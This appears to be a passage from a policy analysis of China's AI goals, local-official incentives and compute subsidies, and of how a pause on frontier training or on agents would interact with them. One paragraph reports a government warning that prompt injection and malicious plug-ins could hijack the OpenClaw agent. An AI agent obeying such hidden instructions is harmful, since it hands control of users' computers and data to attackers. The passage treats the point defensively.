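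Self-improvement, where AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, is more visible in companies than in official goals. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American ones on self-improving systems. The planning commission of Chongqing, a large city in the south-west, titled one section of a Chinese government draft plan "accelerate the endogenous evolution of agents", which could refer to self-improvement or to agents that learn from ordinary use. Neither AI Plus nor the AI chapters of the five-year plan set self-improving AI as a national goal, and the September 2026 update to TC260's safety framework listed it as a risk.

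The newest high-level guidelines, which the Party and the cabinet issued in October 2026, keep both aims. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reports that they call for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technology as well as full implementation of AI Plus. They also warn against blind investment and threaten to hold officials accountable for major losses. Business Standard's *Beyond AI* describes the interest in AGI as one part of a much wider programme that includes chips, quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

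Chinese laboratories have moved faster than the official plans suggest. The Wire China argued in 2026 that two new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, showed that China's focus on deployment doesn't mean it lacks interest in AGI. The models do show that Chinese companies are working near the frontier, but not that the state is committed to AGI. The companies might well have built them without AI Plus.

### Two twelve-month pauses, target by target

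Comparing two hypothetical rules, both starting in January 2027, shows how much the difference between more powerful models and wider use matters. Under the first, no Chinese laboratory may train a model more capable than the best Chinese model at that time. Companies may still sell existing models, make them cheaper and adapt them to particular jobs, and foreign developers are unaffected. Under the second, laboratories may train any model, but nobody in China may put additional AI agents to work for twelve months.

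The table lists the estimated effect of each rule on the main targets. These estimates are inferences from the wording of the targets, not forecasts by any of the analysts above, and they assume that China was otherwise on course to meet the targets.

| Target | No stronger model for a year | No new agents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate above 70 percent by 2027 | Met, since devices and agents can run on existing models | Missed, unless officials count mainly devices |
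| Adoption rate above 90 percent by 2030 | Met, perhaps with a short delay | Delayed, possibly missed |
| Manufacturing, 2027: large models in deep use, datasets, typical applications and benchmark companies | Met | Mostly met |
| Manufacturing, 2027: 1,000 industrial agents | Met | Missed, unless 1,000 are already working |
| Manufacturing, 2027: a globally leading open-source ecosystem | At risk if foreign developers release better open models | Met |
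| Energy, 2027: specialized models, demonstration projects and standards | Met | Mostly met |
| Software, 2028: AI platforms at 20,000 companies | Met | Met |
| Software, 2028: 100 flagship agents | Met | Delayed, but still possible |
| Software, 2028: advanced AI programming tools | Delayed | Met |
| Digital economy's core industries at 12.5 percent of GDP by 2030 | Probably met | Probably met, with slower growth |
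| Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | Already met, by the official count | Already met, by the official count |
| Related industries above 10 trillion yuan by 2030 | Probably met | Probably met, with slower growth |
| World's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 | Delayed, or missed if it means having the best models | Little effect |
| Exploring paths to general AI, no date | Partly delayed | Little effect |
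| The five-year plan's eight binding targets | No direct effect | No direct effect |

A year without stronger models would mainly hurt the goals that have no agreed measure. Programming tools would suffer because they improve quickly with each new model, and Chinese products would fall further behind foreign ones. It would also be harder to claim that the manufacturing plan's open-source goal, as given in the CSET translation, had been met. But officials could still meet most of the numerical targets with existing models. The margin for meeting the related-industries target is harder to judge. In March 2026 the head of the NDRC cited a projection that AI-related output would pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030, but it presumably assumed that models would keep improving.

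The effect of a pause in training depends on its length. A one-year pause ending at the start of 2028 would leave three years to recover, from 2028 through 2030. A pause that lasted until 2030 could leave Chinese companies selling agents far weaker than foreign ones, and customers waiting for more reliable agents might never adopt them. The limit on training would then begin to threaten the adoption targets too, and the promise that the intelligent economy will become a major source of growth.

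The agent rule would immediately conflict with the published targets. A limit on use is milder than a halt to training on the scale of restraint used here, but it would conflict with more of those targets. A freeze on agents would contradict both a goal for 2027 and the premier's current instruction, in the 2026 work report, to speed up their adoption.

The agent rule's effect on the adoption target depends on how Beijing defines the target, and it doesn't appear to have published a definition. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether the 70 and 90 percent targets applied to the six priority areas or to the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most said the text was unclear. He considers the targets close to impossible, but also "more gestural than actual" because nobody has a way to measure them. China Electronics News (2025) repeated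 the targets in its explanation of AI Plus but gave no formula for calculating them.

Chongqing has nonetheless adopted the same measure on a faster schedule. The Chongqing government's action plan of December 2025 set targets of more than 70 percent by 2026 and more than 80 percent by 2027, and its July 2026 plan set a target of more than 90 percent by 2030. The measure is so loose that officials could probably report success during a freeze on agents by counting phones and cars. A freeze would still damage AI Plus, because local officials and companies respond more to the signal from the central leadership than to the exact percentage.

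Beijing has its own reasons to slow agents down. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer argues that AI Plus could cause more trouble by succeeding than by failing, if it removed graduates' jobs faster than the state could respond. In AI Plus itself, the State Council asked for assessments of the risk to employment, and Sheehan reports that taxi drivers in Wuhan had already protested against driverless cars. The authorities can also tolerate short interruptions. In 2025 Chinese technology companies switched off some AI functions nationwide during the four-day university entrance exam to prevent cheating.

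Regulators could also slow agents without freezing them. The May 2026 policy on agents leaves final decisions to users, and officials can count an agent towards the adoption rate whether or not it waits for a person's approval.

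## How do national AI goals become pressure on local officials?

Provincial, city and district governments carry out most of the national AI plans and pay for much of the work. A loosely worded national goal has its strongest effect at these levels, because local leaders can win praise for meeting it or be passed over for promotion if they fail.

### From the cabinet to the district

Liaoning, the north-eastern province with the 100-billion-yuan AI goal, shows how the steps fit together. Its June 2025 plan cites decisions on AI by the Party leadership and the State Council. Provincial officials issued it more than two months before the State Council's AI Plus document. They already had the signal from the leadership's economic conference the previous December.

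Liaoning province translated national AI goals into targets for 2027: a core AI industry worth 100 billion yuan, at least 300 sizeable AI companies, eight industrial clusters and 100 showcase applications that others can copy. Its plan names the provincial departments responsible for nearly all of its 21 tasks, and every city has to help carry out the tasks. The 14 cities and one development zone each get their own plan. Anshan and Benxi, in the steel belt, are among the cities told to create showcases in fields such as smart steel and mining, while Fuxin, Tieling and Chaoyang are to look for uses in wind and solar power. The province's top government leader, in practice the governor, heads the coordination.

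Cities measure themselves against each other. Xiamen's AI plan for 2025 to 2027 has a chapter comparing the city with Tianjin, Nanjing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou. Chongqing, a city that ranks as a province, sent its AI plan for 2026 to 2030 to all its districts. The plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (重庆市人民政府, 2026), names 14 districts and development zones that should build clusters in robotics and other "embodied" AI, and 12, many of them the same, that should build clusters in smart cars.

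The last step is evaluating officials. Party committees appoint and assess the leaders one level below them, so a province judges its mayors and a city judges its district heads. In a 2003 study of rural townships, the political scientist Maria Edin described the signed performance contracts used in these assessments. The contracts divided targets into soft, hard and veto targets, and missing a veto target cancelled an official's other achievements. The results of the yearly evaluation affect bonuses and promotion.

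Neither Liaoning's plan nor Chongqing's gives AI a weight in that scoring. Chongqing promises mid-term and final reviews of the plan, not of individual officials. It labels all 11 of its growth indicators "expected". Its only two binding indicators limit illegal content in training data and set a minimum share of model output that must pass content checks. AI therefore probably counts in an official's evaluation only indirectly, through output, investment, new companies or a national title for the city. Liaoning's plan calls for a mechanism to tolerate and correct mistakes, which gives some protection to an official whose AI project fails, but not to one who ignores AI.

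### The promotion tournament

The best-known explanation of why local officials chase targets so hard is the promotion tournament, a theory developed by the economist Li-An Zhou. Officials of the same rank compete on a measure their superiors choose, usually economic growth, and the winners are promoted. Only relative position counts, so a mayor gains nothing by helping a neighboring one. In 2004 Zhou used this logic to explain why Chinese localities kept building the same industries and protecting them from each other. Copying is also the cautious choice. If robots boom, a city without a robot industry looks badly run, but if they fail, a mayor who backed them looks no worse than the others who did the same.

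Hongbin Li and Zhou tested the theory in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005). They recorded whether the Party secretaries and governors of 28 provinces moved up, stayed at the same level or left office between 1979 and 1995, then checked whether provincial growth predicted the result, controlling for differences such as age and education. Growth one standard deviation above average raised a leader's chance of promotion by roughly a third and lowered the chance of removal by a similar proportion. Because few provincial leaders are promoted in any one year, the increase in the chance of promotion was only a few percentage points. Average growth over a leader's whole time in office predicted the outcome better than growth in a single year.

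Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). They built a database of the Central Committee, the few hundred senior officials elected at each Party congress, and estimated each member's rank, partly from the Party's list of alternate members, which is ordered by votes received. They found no evidence that strong growth earned a higher rank at any congress after the economic reforms began. Ties to top leaders, education and provincial revenue collection mattered instead.

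The two studies measure different things, one moves to better posts and the other rises in the Party's ranking. They also cover different people and partly different years, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Later work suggests that the importance of economic performance depends on the level of government. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan compared provinces, cities and counties in *Does Performance Matter?* (2018) and found that it counted for more in promotions at the lower levels.

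If provincial leaders owe their careers mainly to patrons in Beijing, most would probably follow a leadership that had turned cautious about AI. But competition for promotion is strongest among the county and district officials who hand out grants and deal with companies every week.

Beijing has also tried to change how it judges local officials. In 2013 the Party's personnel department told local authorities to stop ranking officials by GDP alone and to count government debt in their evaluations. Growth still matters, but other results can now help or hurt a mayor's career. Industrial policy adds another way to stand out, since a city can excel in a field that the leadership has named.

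### Three trillion-yuan targets

The 2017 AI plan set off the first local rush into AI. Singer and Sheehan describe provinces and cities competing to become national hubs by issuing AI strategies, building research parks and offering subsidies. Governments were already setting up venture capital funds, an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018, and the plan steered this funding towards AI. The funds reached inland areas that private investors avoided. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, though that total included private and foreign money.

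The goals in the current round are larger. The table's goals for Beijing and Wuhan come from CNA's *China is betting on bigger tech hubs for growth*. Zhejiang's comes from Jiemian's *Zhejiang targets 1 trillion yuan in AI industry revenue by 2027*, Jiangsu's from 环球网's *江苏提出目标:2027年人工智能产业规模迈过万亿元大关* (2026), and Shandong's from Haibao News' *Shandong Releases Action Plan for Development of AI Industry* (2025). Tianjin's comes from *天津市促进人工智能创新发展三年行动方案（2025-2027年）*, a draft the city released for comment.

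| Place | Goal (yuan) | By | What the goal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | Over 1 trillion | 2027 | Core AI revenue of larger companies |
| Jiangsu | Over 1 trillion | 2027 | AI industry |
| Beijing | Over 1 trillion | Within two years of early 2026 | Core AI industry |
| Shandong | Over 200 billion | 2027 | Core AI industry |
| Liaoning | 100 billion | 2027 | Core AI industry |
| Tianjin (draft) | Over 100 billion | 2027 | Revenue of core AI companies |
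| Wuhan | Over 80 billion | 2026 | AI industry output |
| Chongqing | Over 250 billion | 2030 | Core industries of the "intelligent economy" |

Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Beijing alone are aiming for AI industries worth a combined total of more than 3 trillion yuan by about 2028, while the industry ministry puts the whole country's core AI industry at 1.2 trillion. Some of the gap reflects real ambition, but local officials also seem to count more generously than the ministry. Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) reports 637 billion yuan of output in 2025 from Shanghai's larger AI companies and a core industry of more than 300 billion in Guangdong. Together these make up over three-quarters of the national total, which leaves implausibly little for Beijing, Zhejiang and everywhere else.

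A tournament among local officials needs a measure they can't easily adjust, and AI output is easy to adjust. A city that misses its goal can relabel a phone factory as an AI business. Local targets, like the national ones, are therefore a weaker obstacle to restraint than they look, though the companies, buildings and jobs behind the numbers would be harder to relabel.

According to Xinhua, the 2026 to 2030 plans of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all target "global AI competitiveness" and comprehensive leadership in technology, industry and applications. For these three, unlike Liaoning, leading the world might well mean having the best models, because many of China's strongest developers are headquartered there. A halt to frontier training would hurt their plans the most.

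Xinhua, the state news agency, presents the regions as complementing each other, with memory chips in Anhui, optical equipment in Hubei and data centres in places with cheap power, such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. It has reason to emphasise harmony, but independent analysts partly agree. Chen Ling of Johns Hopkins University told CNA that every national wave produces similar local waves, though places do develop their own strengths over time. She was more worried that officials still push supply, through research spending and state funds, without knowing whether customers will follow. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics saw some discipline in the new five-year plan, because it names three leading hubs instead of inviting every city to take part.

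Local plans for computing power can be similar. In February 2024 the trade newspaper China Electronics News surveyed that year's provincial work reports (中国电子报, 2024). Guizhou aimed for 200,000 AI chips and Anhui for 12,000 petaflops of AI computing power, and Shandong, Tianjin and Sichuan also planned to expand their computing power.

### Xi's question to the provinces

In July 2025, at a Beijing conference on urban development, Xi Jinping himself complained that local governments were pursuing the same industries. The People's Daily put his words on its front page. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) translates him as saying that new projects are "always the same few things", namely AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and then asking whether every province should be developing industries in these areas. Engadget's *Xi Jinping warns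 against China's overinvestment in EVs and AI*, which relays the Financial Times, gives nearly the same translation.

According to the Financial Times, Xi also said that evaluations of officials should consider how much debt they run up as well as GDP growth and the number of big projects, and he criticised officials who push hasty development and leave others with the consequences. In the text of the speech, which the Party journal Qiushi (2026) published the following January, he told cities to build on their own strengths and "avoid homogeneous competition".

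Xi was objecting to waste and debt, and he said nothing about dangerous models. Still, his remark shows that the leader can publicly question the AI drive without abandoning the national goals. Six weeks later, at a briefing on AI Plus, NDRC official Zhang Kailin promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI (Fortune, 2025). Liaoning had already warned in its plan, before Xi spoke, against everyone rushing in at once.

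The rush continued after Xi's question. Shandong announced its target in December 2025 and Jiangsu in January 2026, and the Party and the cabinet still had to repeat the warning in their October 2026 guidelines. Officials had apparently heard the instructions both to build AI and to build it sensibly, and found the first easier to act on.

### Subsidies for an agent that regulators distrusted

Within a few days in March 2026, local governments in China competed to subsidize the AI agent OpenClaw and central authorities issued a security warning about it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, runs programs and handles files on users' own computers. It spread quickly in China, and Teiss reports that children and retirees joined developers at a set-up session that Tencent held in Shenzhen.

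On 7 March, Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft measures to support the AI agent OpenClaw. Two days later, *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies, despite Beijing's security concerns* (Baptista) reported that regulators were already warning about the agent's access to personal data. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, counts six districts and local authorities that issued draft packages within a week, offering up to 20 million yuan per recipient. The packages looked nearly identical, with free installation, help with computing costs and support for "one-person companies", in which a single founder relies on AI agents instead of staff. Fortune (2026) reports grants of up to 10 million yuan in Longgang and up to 5 million in Wuxi, and Yicai Global's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* lists compute vouchers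 worth up to 10 million in Hefei.

On 10 March, the national computer emergency response team warned that attackers could take full control of OpenClaw because of its extensive permissions and weak default settings, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026). The team cited existing cases of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent, and of malicious plug-ins. Its advice included isolating the software, restricting plug-ins to trusted sources and installing security updates (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

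This was a mild clash of priorities. The team told people how to use OpenClaw more safely but did not ban it, so a district could fund the agent and still follow the advice. Authorities also reportedly warned government agencies and state-owned companies against installing it on work devices, according to *China's OpenClaw boom*. *China's OpenClaw boom* found no unified central policy and suggests that the central government was tacitly letting local experiments continue. The cities of Beijing and Shanghai offered no incentives of their own for OpenClaw. The sums were also maximums in draft measures, so they give little indication of how much districts eventually paid.

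The episode is still revealing about motives. Longgang had set up China's first AI and robotics bureau the year before, and it justified its measures by citing a recent central government report in favour of future industries, Teiss reports. Longgang's officials could therefore present themselves as loyal to Beijing while acting against the advice of one of its agencies. Some offices went further than subsidies. Shenzhen Government Online describes a product nicknamed "Government Lobster" running on a government network under existing cloud protections, with other departments interested in buying it. (OpenClaw's logo is a lobster.)

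### Inspections and orders

If Beijing restricted what companies may do with AI agents, city and provincial offices would do much of the checking, across thousands of companies. They could weaken the rule by inspecting rarely, accepting weak paperwork or treating risky uses as ordinary ones. Local rules already leave room for this. Chongqing's municipal government promises strict entry rules for high-risk uses and lenient supervision for low-risk ones, with observation and transition periods for new technology. An official whose district is counting on companies that use agents has a reason to classify their uses as low-risk.

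Conditions on release would be harder, but not impossible, to weaken. Developers submit their models through provincial branches of the CAC, and the national regulator takes part in approving them, so local officials can't approve a banned model by themselves. They can lobby for faster approval, though, and Liaoning has promised to "optimise" the handling of registrations. Xinhua lists Beijing's 259 registered models and Shanghai's 169 among the signs of their strength in AI, which gives cities a reason to get more models registered, even though the procedure is meant as a check.

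A halt to frontier training would depend much less on local cooperation. Only a few Chinese companies can train such models, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, and central officials can deal with their executives directly. When regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public in 2020, its home city of Hangzhou had no power to save the listing. RAND describes industrial policy under Xi as increasingly centralised, with tools for disciplining local governments as well as companies. Mayors could complain about lost investment, and provincial leaders might take the complaint to Beijing, but neither could overrule the Party's top leadership.

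Keeping a halt in force for years would again involve local officials. Someone would have to check what large data centres were running, and some of those centres belong to local governments or companies close to them. Officials in a city with idle chips and a missed target might not check carefully. Beijing could send its own inspectors, as it has done for pollution and corruption, but it would have to keep sending them for as long as the halt lasted.

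Without the AI plans, mayors would still compete, probably over batteries, electric cars or whatever else the leadership favoured, and they would still protect their companies from regulators. The plans give a large number of officials a personal stake in AI, which could fade if Beijing began rewarding something else. Liaoning's officials needed only a signal from the leadership to start writing AI targets, and a clear enough signal in the other direction might stop them writing more. What they had already built and borrowed for would remain.

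## What do compute subsidies and state investment tie the government to?

Every level of government in China subsidises AI computing, from district grants towards a start-up's rent to long-term national bonds. Some of this support would be much harder to withdraw than the rest. A city can close a grant scheme within months, but a company that borrowed to build a data centre must repay the loan whether or not its chips are in use.

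### Vouchers for rented chips

With a compute voucher, a company usually pays a data centre to rent chips, then asks the city to refund part of the bill. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) traces the national push for vouchers to a meeting in December 2023, after which the NDRC recommended them to local governments. Typical vouchers were worth $140,000 to $200,000, though Zhejiang offered up to 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

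Chinese government rules for the city of Beijing's 2026 vouchers set four levels of support:

| Who can apply | Share of the bill, at most | Maximum (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutes working on world models, robotics, AI for science or agents | 50% | 30 million |
| Companies on selected industrial AI projects, with compute contracts of at least 20 million yuan | 20% | 5 million |
| Open-source projects | 20% | 1 million |
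| Newly registered models, including agents | 10% | 300,000 |

National, city and district money together can cover at most half of any one contract. The city also does not support hardware that national authorities have declared a security risk or advised against, which probably means some foreign chips.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the city set aside 600 million yuan for vouchers covering up to 30 percent of a company's compute rent, and 300 million yuan for "model vouchers", which help companies pay to use existing models. A short newswire item, GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026), puts the city's compute vouchers at 1 billion yuan a year. If each covered 30 percent of a bill, they would support about 3.3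 billion yuan of rentals.

Compute vouchers do little to tie governments down. Shanghai takes applications in quarterly rounds, and Beijing reimburses bills for past months. Jiangxi province reserves the right to revise its scheme as policy changes, according to rules from its planning commission, 江西省发展改革委 (2026). A city could end its vouchers without defaulting on anyone, though start-ups would be disappointed.

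### Cheap power in the west

Since 2022, Beijing's Eastern Data, Western Computing programme has steered data centres towards western and northern regions with plentiful wind and solar power. Officials now describe the layout as eight national hubs, ten clusters and three zones that pair computing with electricity supply. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) gives Inner Mongolia as an example. Renewable power there costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, cold air can cool the machines for nearly ten months a year, and data reaches Beijing in 5 milliseconds or less. By mid-2026, 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies had moved in, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan.

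Most of that is private money, which the state attracts with land, cables and power. In late October 2026, Chinese state television reported that 26 computing centres were under large-scale construction in Horinger, a development zone in Inner Mongolia. At Qingyang, in Gansu province, workers were finishing a site with more than 12,000 server racks for training and running large models.

Some local governments also cut the price of electricity for large technology companies. Tom's Hardware's *China and America's AI war isn't just about compute, it's about energy* names ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the beneficiaries and describes the discounts as a way to move them off foreign chips. Chinese chips generally need more electricity for the same work, so cheap power offsets one of their drawbacks. A data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a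 discount of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save it about 88 million yuan a year, nearly three times Beijing's largest voucher.

### State funds and state customers

The largest state AI fund, based in Shanghai, has 60 billion yuan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). It is probably the $8.2 billion fund for start-ups listed in RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). Cities have also bought shares in model developers. In March 2025 Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised more than 1 billion yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou and 500 million from a state-owned group in Zhuhai. Owning shares ties a city to frontier training more directly than issuing vouchers does, because the shares would probably lose value if Beijing stopped the company from training its next model.

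State companies support the industry by building data centres and filling them with Chinese equipment. China Mobile has started work on a 1-billion-yuan computing centre in Taizhou, Zhejiang, with room for more than 1,000 servers, according to Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization*. In Zhengzhou, in central China, the main site of the national supercomputing network runs more than 60,000 Chinese AI chips. These purchases give Chinese chip makers steady orders while their products are still catching up with Nvidia's.

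### What 2,185 exaflops and 71.4 percent mean

China's official total of "intelligent" compute reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 percent from a year earlier, Xinhua reported. That implies about 790 exaflops in June 2025. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The NDRC said at a government press conference that the total was 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026, so capacity grew by roughly 16 percent in the next three months.

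It is hard to judge from the total how well China could train frontier models. Chips can do more calculations per second when they use less precise numbers, and Xinhua does not give the precision behind the official figure. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) reports that a new Huawei machine with 1,024 linked chips delivers 1 exaflop with 8-bit numbers and 2 exaflops with 4-bit numbers. Reaching 2,185 exaflops would take about 2.2 million of these chips at the 8-bit rate, but only half as many at the 4-bit rate. Capacity spread over many sites is also less useful for training one very large model, which needs thousands of chips working closely together.

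The industry ministry put the utilisation rate at 71.4 percent. The figure covers all computing facilities, not just those for AI, and Xinhua does not explain how the ministry calculated it. It could count chips that customers have rented or chips that are actually working. In the sample form for Shanghai's vouchers, a company rents 128 chips for 90 days and keeps them busy 88 percent of the time, so their utilisation would be 100 percent by the first measure and 88 percent by the second.

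An average can also hide wide variation. Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption* reported in 2025 that some western sites were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. More recently, Chinese government television said that sharing work between centres had raised use of the supercomputing network from under 50 percent to full load. If the 71.4 percent figure did apply to AI computing, about 625 exaflops would be idle, roughly four-fifths of the country's total capacity a year earlier. Yet Dong Longfei, an executive at the chip maker Moore Threads, told the China Securities Journal that computing power was in short supply. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he could be right about the good chips. Developers may be queuing for large, well-connected clusters while older or badly placed machines sit idle.

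### The 2-trillion-yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion (2 trillion yuan) on data centres over five years. Its unnamed sources said the talks were at an early stage and the details could change. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state companies would run most of the centres. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, and officials hoped to connect the country's scattered sites by 2028.

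Most of the money would come from central government debt, including special bonds that usually run for more than ten years, and from state investment funds. Bank loans and private capital would supplement it. The sum excludes spending by Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies. Avcioglu (2026) noted at the time that neither the NDRC nor the finance ministry had announced such a programme.

The NDRC gave a larger number the following month. On 31 July its spokesperson Jiang Yi said computing networks should attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). *十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026) attributes the estimate to unnamed institutions. It is a forecast of investment from all sources, not a state budget, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Bloomberg's report.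 In June another NDRC spokesperson had said market forces would play the decisive role, which is hard to reconcile with a network financed mainly by government bonds.

In October, the Chinese government instructed officials to speed up work on the computing network as part of a national plan for digital development. *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) describes a November plan whose goals include clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Coverage of the two plans gave no spending total comparable to Bloomberg's.

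The table below compares the estimates, spread evenly over five years, with China's 2025 GDP of about 140 trillion yuan. The last row covers a single year of the Six Networks, a programme that groups computing with water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics.

| Estimate | Source | Per year (yuan) | Share of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan for data centres | Bloomberg, unnamed sources | 400 billion | 0.3% |
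| 4 trillion yuan for computing networks | NDRC, mostly company money | 800 billion | 0.6% |
| 5 trillion yuan for data centres and the power grid | Bloomberg, unnamed sources | 1 trillion | 0.7% |
| Six Networks and related areas in 2026 | NDRC | Over 7 trillion | 5% |

GDP will grow over the period, so the five-year shares would be slightly lower. By Bloomberg's count, American technology companies planned to spend $725 billion on AI in 2026, about two and a half times the Chinese plan's five-year total.

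Computing is also a small part of the Six Networks. 鉅亨網's *25兆元人民幣規模 中國啟動「六張網」超級基建* forecasts that computing will receive a little over 400 billion yuan in 2026, around 6 percent of the total. Beijing launched the Six Networks partly to raise demand and steady growth. The leadership could get that stimulus without more computing power by putting more money into pipes and power lines, which are each due to receive about 5 trillion yuan by 2030.

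### Who would lose money

Central government bonds would be the weakest source of lock-in. The finance ministry repays them from general revenue, so it can pay bondholders even if the data centres earn nothing. But operators often write off AI chips in about five years, so taxpayers could still be paying for the first chips after operators had scrapped them. The government might then want to buy the next generation of chips to keep the buildings useful.

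Local state companies are more exposed to losses. *Liaowang*, a Chinese government news magazine, interviewed the head of one that had built a computing centre to help its city attract investment. Private operators had turned the work down because the city wanted low prices. The city subsidised the centre's users rather than the company. The company earned enough to cover its running costs but not the falling value of its equipment.

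If a city-owned company bought 1 billion yuan of servers to rent out and wrote them off over five years, it would need to earn 200 million yuan a year above its running costs to recover the purchase price. For a company already losing money, any rule that cut rentals would increase the loss, and the city would have to cover it or let the company fail. City leaders would therefore have a financial reason to oppose the rule, in addition to their career reasons for promoting AI.

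Local demand is often too small to fill the new centres. *Liaowang* found one city in the Yangtze delta that had copied its neighbours' voucher schemes and could not give all its vouchers away. Elsewhere, local demand would fill less than a third of a large centre's capacity. The obvious remedy for a mayor with an empty data centre is more AI use. Limits on agents would therefore hurt the centres' owners more than limits on training would, as long as customers could rent the chips to run existing models.

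Chip makers would lose more from a training halt. Huawei, Moore Threads and others are designing machines that link hundreds or thousands of chips, and training very large models is one of the main reasons to buy them. Beijing also wants these companies to succeed, because it wants to stop depending on American technology. An official arguing for a halt would face the objection that it would weaken China against the United States. The companies could still sell chips for running models, though. RAND reported in June 2025 that fewer than ten models had been trained on Huawei hardware, so Huawei's AI business can't have depended much on frontier training at that point.

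Officials can also point to larger economic gains. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a research academy under the industry ministry, claims that every yuan invested in computing power can generate 3 to 4 yuan of output, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power*. At that rate, cancelling 400 billion yuan of data centres would forgo 1.2 to 1.6 trillion yuan of output, or roughly 1 percent of GDP. The loss would be smaller if the money went to something else or if the centres would have had no customers.

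### Waste, and limits from above

RAND expects the subsidies to help Chinese AI companies compete, but it attributes most of the industry's growth to innovation by private technology firms. It calls parts of the policy wasteful, citing for example the inefficient allocation of chips among companies, but does not estimate how much capacity is wasted. If badly placed chips add little to China's best models, the case for lock-in is weaker, because Beijing could withdraw support for them and lose little capability. Their owners would still have debts, though, and might resist.

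Beijing already restricts some data centre construction. According to *Liaowang*, the central authorities review projects by local governments and state companies and impose technical standards, to prevent idle capacity and push building towards the national hubs. Those powers could in principle support a safety rule, because officials can refuse a project before anyone has invested in it.

But cities have found ways around them. Some ask a private company to build the centre and help recruit other firms. In other places a state company buys servers and rents them out without formally building a data centre. One manager told the magazine that this avoided "window guidance", the informal instructions that Chinese regulators give companies. Officials could try the same methods to evade a limit on training, though large clusters would be harder to hide because they need a lot of electricity.

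### How much reaches frontier training?

Vouchers probably fund little training of large general-purpose models. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found that they could pay for small, specialised models or for running existing ones, but not for training at that scale. By a rough calculation, renting 10,000 chips for 90 days at an assumed 10 yuan per chip-hour would cost 216 million yuan, and Beijing's largest voucher would cover about 14 percent of that. Only research institutes can get that voucher, and a company that registers a new model can claim at most 300,000 yuan. Vouchers also don't increase the supply of chips, as the analyst Charlie Chai pointed out in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*.

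Electricity discounts for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are more likely to support frontier training, since all three build large models. But the discounts also cover the power these companies use to run models for huge numbers of users. The state's big clusters could support frontier training too. 鉅亨網 counts 42 Chinese clusters with at least 10,000 chips, some of them presumably private. The Zhengzhou site is big enough for serious training, but it also serves scientific computing and everyday AI use.

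Demand for computing power in China seems to be moving from training AI models to using them. Chinese users and companies processed more than 140 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025. 中国证券报 (2026) reports that Shanghai's computing industry has shifted its focus from training general models to specialised training, running models and building applications. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) cites a study by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that attributes the surge to AI agents. Inspur profits from the surge, but the token counts also indicate growing use. If the trend continues, most subsidised chips would still be needed after a halt to frontier training.

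### Could Beijing use the network as a switch?

State ownership could also make restraint easier. If state companies ran most of China's data centres, the leadership could order them to refuse large training jobs and would not need to pass a law or persuade shareholders. In a November 2026 plan, the industry ministry, the CAC and the NDRC promised to build a single national platform for monitoring and allocating computing power. With access to the platform, the CAC might be able to see which customers were using thousands of chips at once.

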